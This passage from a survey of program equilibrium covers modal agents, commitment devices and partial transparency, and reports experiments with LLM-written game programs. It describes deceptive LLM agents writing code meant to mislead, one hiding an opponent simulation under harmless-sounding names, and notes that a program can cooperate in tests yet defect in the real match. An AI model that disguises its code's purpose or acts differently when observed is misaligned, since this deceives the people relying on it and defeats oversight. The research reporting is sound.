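The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

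All three types of agent scored highest against cooperative agents. The payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited them to a degree that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as moderate. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The payoff-maximising agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, but results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies based on the agents' plans and code. In its classification, the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. These categories describe what the programs seem designed to do and don't measure how well they did it.

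One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned to write a program that would simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like an equally simple rule. The finished program simulates the opponent under harmless-sounding function names but has no decoy, so an opponent that read the code carefully could have noticed the simulation.

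Over the ten rewrites, the programs relied less and less on reading the opponent's code during play. They relied on it most in the first round, when the agents had no earlier program to study. In later rounds, the agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing their own, and only 9.9% of the new programs showed no reaction to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler. Most agents abandoned code analysis for versions of tit-for-tat, which respond only to the opponent's earlier moves. In the Coin Game, where no well-known strategy was available, the programs became more complex until the last round.

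The move to tit-for-tat limits what the experiment can show about modal combat. In a one-shot game there are no earlier moves to respond to, so a program can make its cooperation conditional only by using the opponent's code. In this experiment the agents could respond to earlier moves instead, and they mostly did.

A smaller experiment tested code reading more directly. Researchers told pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs, without coordinating, that cooperate if the opponent's code is similar to their own. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs could cooperate without having identical code, so they avoided CliqueBot's main weakness. However, the instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting how often the opponent's code mentions cooperating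 and defecting, and a defector could easily pass those by adding a few unused lines. The programs met only others written under the same instructions, so their cooperation rate does not measure how well they resist exploitation.

Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated an evolving population of the three types of agent, based on each type's average payoff against every type. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs came from 50-round matches. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents replaced the other two types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. They call these stable populations approximate program equilibria. But a program equilibrium requires that no other program could do better, and the simulation compares only three sets of instructions.

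## What happens in other games, with more players, or with a partial view of the opponent?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the outcome they reach when they cannot read each other's code. Each agent only has to check that the other will cooperate. Other games can have several good outcomes that the players rank differently, or no stable outcome. In practice, players often know something about the opponent's program but cannot read all of it.

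### Agents for larger games

A modal agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only one formula, because it defects whenever it doesn't cooperate. In a game with more actions, an agent has one formula for each action, and GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas holds. The letters in the formulas stand for statements such as "player 3 takes action b in this match". As before, every letter is inside a box, and the formulas may also refer to what the others would do if a simpler agent took this agent's place. Players can have different actions, so an agent's definition must also specify which player it represents. The level method still gives exactly one result for every match.

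FairBot's approach also works in many of these games. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player takes a fixed action, and another outcome that every player prefers. Each player submits an agent that plays its part in the better outcome if PA proves that all the others play theirs. Otherwise, the agent plays its part in the equilibrium.

As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem guarantees that the agents find their proofs, so the players get the better outcome. If one player switches to a program that does something else, the others find no proof and play their equilibrium strategies, so the player who switched gets at most its equilibrium payoff.

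This works for any number of players, but it assumes that they have already agreed on a better outcome and that the game has an equilibrium in fixed actions to return to.

Matching pennies has no such equilibrium. In this game, Row wins if both players show the same side of a coin, and Column wins otherwise. The only equilibrium of the ordinary game is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

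Suppose the players submit modal agents, which always make the same move against the same opponent. Both agents show heads (H) at level 0. At each higher level, Row's agent copies what Column's agent showed one level below, and Column's agent shows the opposite of what Row's agent showed there. Each agent ignores whatever happens above its limit, which in this example is level 1 for Row's agent and level 3 for Column's.

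| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's agent | H | H | T | T | T |
| Column's agent | H | T | T | H | H |

Column wins because Row's agent stops adjusting first, and Row would win if the limits were swapped. Every modal agent's action settles at some level, so each player tries to name the larger number.

The modal version of matching pennies has no equilibrium, even if players choose their agents at random. The modal agents can be put in a numbered list, so any random choice falls within some finite part of that list with probability as close to 1 as we like. The other player can pick a limit high enough to beat every agent in that part. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win almost all the time, which is impossible. If agents may randomise their own moves, an equilibrium does exist, because each player can submit an agent that tosses a fair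 coin.

### Agreements that groups cannot improve on

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy alone. A *strong Nash equilibrium* also requires that no group of players can gain by switching together while the others keep their strategies. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and the two players would both gain by switching to cooperation together.

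In the modal version, the players are in a strong equilibrium when one uses FairBot and the other uses PrudentBot. The two agents cooperate, and each player gets 2. Neither player can get more by switching alone, because the remaining agent is unexploitable. The players can't both gain by switching together either. Their payoffs add up to 4 when both cooperate and less otherwise, so if one player gets more than 2, the other gets less.

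This argument depends on the payoffs. Suppose defecting against a cooperator pays 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each, but the players could do better. If each cooperated independently with probability 4/7, they would average about 3.29 each. If a fair coin chose one to cooperate and the other to defect, they would average 5 each.

Modal agents can toss this coin themselves, using their level-0 actions. An agent's level-0 action never directly affects its payoff, but the opponent's agent can respond to it. Row chooses at random between an agent that cooperates at level 0 and one that defects there. Column chooses at random between an agent that copies Row's level-0 action at all later levels and one that reverses it. Both of Row's agents end up taking the opposite action from Column's agent.

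| | Column's agent copies | Column's agent reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent cooperates at level 0** | Row gets 10, Column 0 | Row gets 0, Column 10 |
| **Row's agent defects at level 0** | Row gets 0, Column 10 | Row gets 10, Column 0 |

These four agents do not form an equilibrium, because Column could submit DefectBot and get 10 from both of Row's agents. The players can prevent this by adding tests to their agents, but then they need an infinite series of agents with ever higher ranks. Suppose Row's mix had a highest-ranked agent X that averaged more than 2. X would have to exploit some agent Y in Column's mix. Column could replace Y with a version that recognises X from its behaviour and defects against it, but otherwise acts like Y. No agent in Row's mix refers to X, so none of the others would respond to the change, and Column would gain.

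With three players, a strong equilibrium may be impossible. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins. If at least two proposals match, the pirates divide the coins that way. Otherwise, they throw the coins overboard. Whatever the outcome, some pair of pirates gets at most two-thirds of the coins between them. That pair can do better by agreeing to leave the third pirate with nothing. Reading each other's programs doesn't change this, because two pirates who agree can ignore the third.

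Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006; journal version *Strong mediated equilibrium*, 2009) tried to protect against such groups by adding a *mediator*, a reliable party that plays for anyone who chooses to use it. The mediator follows a published rule based on the messages it receives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could cooperate for both players if both sign up, and defect for a player who signs up alone. This works much like CliqueBot, with signing up in place of submitting the same text. They show that mediators make desirable behaviour stable against groups in "a rich class of settings". The pirates' game is outside that class because any two pirates can bypass the mediator and decide the outcome themselves.

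### Two good outcomes

A different difficulty arises when the players disagree about which of several good outcomes is best. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a buyer and a seller in a real estate office with many contracts to choose from. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one.

Suppose a seller and a buyer can each sign one of two contracts, one with a high price and one with a low price. If both sign the high-price contract, the seller gets 3 and the buyer gets 2. If both sign the low-price contract, the seller gets 2 and the buyer gets 3. Otherwise there is no sale and both get 0. Both sales are efficient, since neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

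Let each player choose between two modal agents:

- The *firm* agent signs its preferred contract if PA+1 proves that the other player signs it. Otherwise, it signs nothing.
- The *flexible* agent also starts with its preferred contract, and signs it if PA proves that the other player does. If not, it signs the other contract if PA+1 proves that the other player signs that one. If both searches fail, it signs nothing.

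The level method gives these results, where "high" and "low" are the contracts an agent signs.

| Match | Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firm | Seller's | high | high | none | none |
| | Buyer's | low | low | none | none |
| Both flexible | Seller's | high | low | none | none |
| | Buyer's | low | high | none | none |
| Flexible seller, firm buyer | Seller's | high | low | low | low |
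| | Buyer's | low | low | low | low |

Two firm agents miss both sales because neither ever signs the contract that the other wants. Two flexible agents also miss both, although each would accept either contract, because they give way at the same level and so swap positions without matching. A sale goes through only if one agent is firm and the other is flexible, and then the firm one gets its preferred price.

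| | Firm buyer | Flexible buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm seller** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Flexible seller** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Choosing between these programs is therefore no easier than choosing between the contracts. Kalai and colleagues use the same payoffs for a dispute over something two people cannot share, such as custody of a child. Each player either insists or yields, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. Here, a firm agent insists and a flexible agent yields.

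If both players submit agents that look for a proof that the other signs the high-price contract, Löb's theorem guarantees a sale at the high price. The same holds for the low price, so the theorem doesn't help the players choose between them. Both agents have to look for a proof of the same statement, and each player would rather the other gave way. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), earlier research on program games concentrated on equilibria and did not study what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. The paper compares this with Rabin's work on games in which the players talk first. In bargaining, players are guaranteed a certain minimum payoff if they know each other's strategies, but not if their beliefs may be wrong.

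### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues' main result is that a rich enough set of commitments can support almost any outcome the players might agree on. In their model, each player delegates the choice of action to a *commitment device*, such as a lawyer, a newspaper advertisement or a computer program. The device determines the action based on the opponent's device.

A program agent does not respond directly to the opponent's action, because rules that do so can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If each advertisement must instead give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor could publish, the two prices are always determined.

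Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every finite two-player game, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising together, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold it down to. Players can also refuse to commit and play the ordinary game. Tennenholtz's similar theorem about programs covers only the outcomes that players can reach by randomising independently, so it leaves out arrangements such as a single coin toss that decides which player gets 10.

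Each device in the proof has a fallback action, a number between 0 and 1, and a plan that gives a probability for every outcome.

1. If both devices name the same plan, add their numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result picks one of the plan's outcomes.
2. If the plans differ, or a player has declined to commit, both players take their fallback actions.

Neither player can bias the choice of outcome, because if the opponent draws its number uniformly from 0 to 1, the result is also uniform over that range, whatever number the player picks. If a player names a different plan, the opponent plays a fallback action chosen to minimize that player's payoff. The method also works with more than two players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their random choices. Programs that simulate their opponents needed shared random numbers for the same purpose.

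Devices can also pass on information. In another example from the same paper, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people have to meet where it is to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at home. If they cannot communicate, they succeed at most two-thirds of the time. With devices, each person can choose a stubborn one, which stays at home, or a flexible one, which goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it isn't. If each person chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at home, they always meet in the right place. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this work to devices that reveal private information under certain conditions, and proves a folk theorem for them.

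But the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. In the house sale, the equilibrium outcomes include the high price, the low price, a lottery between them and no sale. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that reaching any particular equilibrium takes "a high degree of coordination". They find it hard to imagine the buyer and seller signing the same contract without talking first, but think it fairly likely if they do talk, even if nothing they say is binding.

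A lottery can at least make the agreement fair, and it doesn't need an outsider to toss a coin. In the custody example, each player signs a contract and attaches a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, one player gets custody, and if they differ, the other does. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other writes. But the players still have to sign the same lottery contract, and someone who expects the other to give way may prefer to hold out for 3.

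### Programs that only partly know their opponent

All the agents above have access to the opponent's full program. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a belief about the opponent, which assigns a probability to each program in a fixed library. A *transparency map* determines which belief a program receives for each possible opponent. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the actual opponent, and with no transparency, the belief is the same for every opponent.

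TauDupocBot adapts DupocBot to this setting. For each program to which its belief assigns some probability, it searches for a short proof that the program would cooperate if it were certain of facing TauDupocBot. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α. This number, called the *caution parameter*, is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that TauDupocBot needs stronger evidence to cooperate.

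Unlike DupocBot, TauDupocBot can be exploited. Its proofs are just as reliable, but they may be about the wrong program. For example, if α is 0.8 and TauDupocBot's belief assigns probability 0.85 to programs that cooperate with it and 0.15 to DefectBot, TauDupocBot cooperates. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, TauDupocBot is exploited.

TauDupocBot can also mispredict its opponent even when it assigns most of its probability to the right program. It proves what the opponent would do if the opponent were certain of facing TauDupocBot. In the match, the opponent acts on its own belief, which may be less certain, so it might defect after all.

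### When deviations are undetectable

Partial knowledge supports cooperation only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its program's action without changing the information the opponent's program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief *b* that program might receive, and any action *a*, there must be another program that produces the same belief in the opponent as the original and takes action *a* when it receives *b*.

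If both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits a single program with certainty, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. The proof takes an equilibrium in which Row's program plays a and Column's program plays b:

1. Let x be Row's best reply to b in the ordinary game.
2. Row can switch to a program that looks the same to Column's program and plays x.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b.
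4. Row therefore gets the payoff for playing x against b. Since no switch can be profitable in an equilibrium, a must already be as good a reply to b as x is.
5. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

Conversely, the players can reach any such equilibrium of the ordinary game by each submitting a program that always takes the same action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

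Suppose Column's program observes only how Row's program behaves in a fixed set of tests. Row can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real match. The tests can deter this only if Row's program can't distinguish the real match from a test.

Economists had already debated a related question about players who hire agents to act for them. Kalai and colleagues report that Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring an agent cannot really change the equilibrium if the opponent can't see the agent's instructions. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

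### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Between no transparency and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues measured cooperation by experiment. They used the same eight programs and payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their study of evolving populations, but adapted the programs to act on beliefs. A belief gives the highest probability to the actual opponent and more probability to programs that resemble it than to programs that don't. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways:

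- *Behavioural* signals count how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently.
- *Syntactic* signals count how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as six equally likely programs would, and 0.48 leaves about as much as three would.

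For each level of caution, the researchers raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated the equilibria. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

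Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at 0.48. In simulations, all evolving populations reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and nearly all settled on mutual defection below it. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations kept cycling among four programs and about 20% of matches ended in mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, even above the threshold, because a program that ignores its belief and defects can't be induced to cooperate.

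More cautious programs need more transparency because they have to rule out more of the library. At a caution of 1, TauDupocBot cooperates only if every program it considers possible passes its test. It therefore never cooperates unless transparency is complete, because the signals otherwise give some probability to every program in the library, including DefectBot, which fails the test.

The thresholds depend heavily on this way of using beliefs. The theorem about undetectable deviations does not explain the defection below the thresholds, because even a little transparency gives each of the eight programs its own distinct belief. The actual opponent always has the highest probability, so a program that assumed it was facing the likeliest candidate would always be right and could act as if it had full transparency. The experiment therefore shows how much evidence programs with a fixed caution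 level need, not how little information could support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues mention other ways to combine the probabilities but don't test them.

The single threshold also depends on their usual assumption that the proof budget is too small to prove that a search fails. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency increases.
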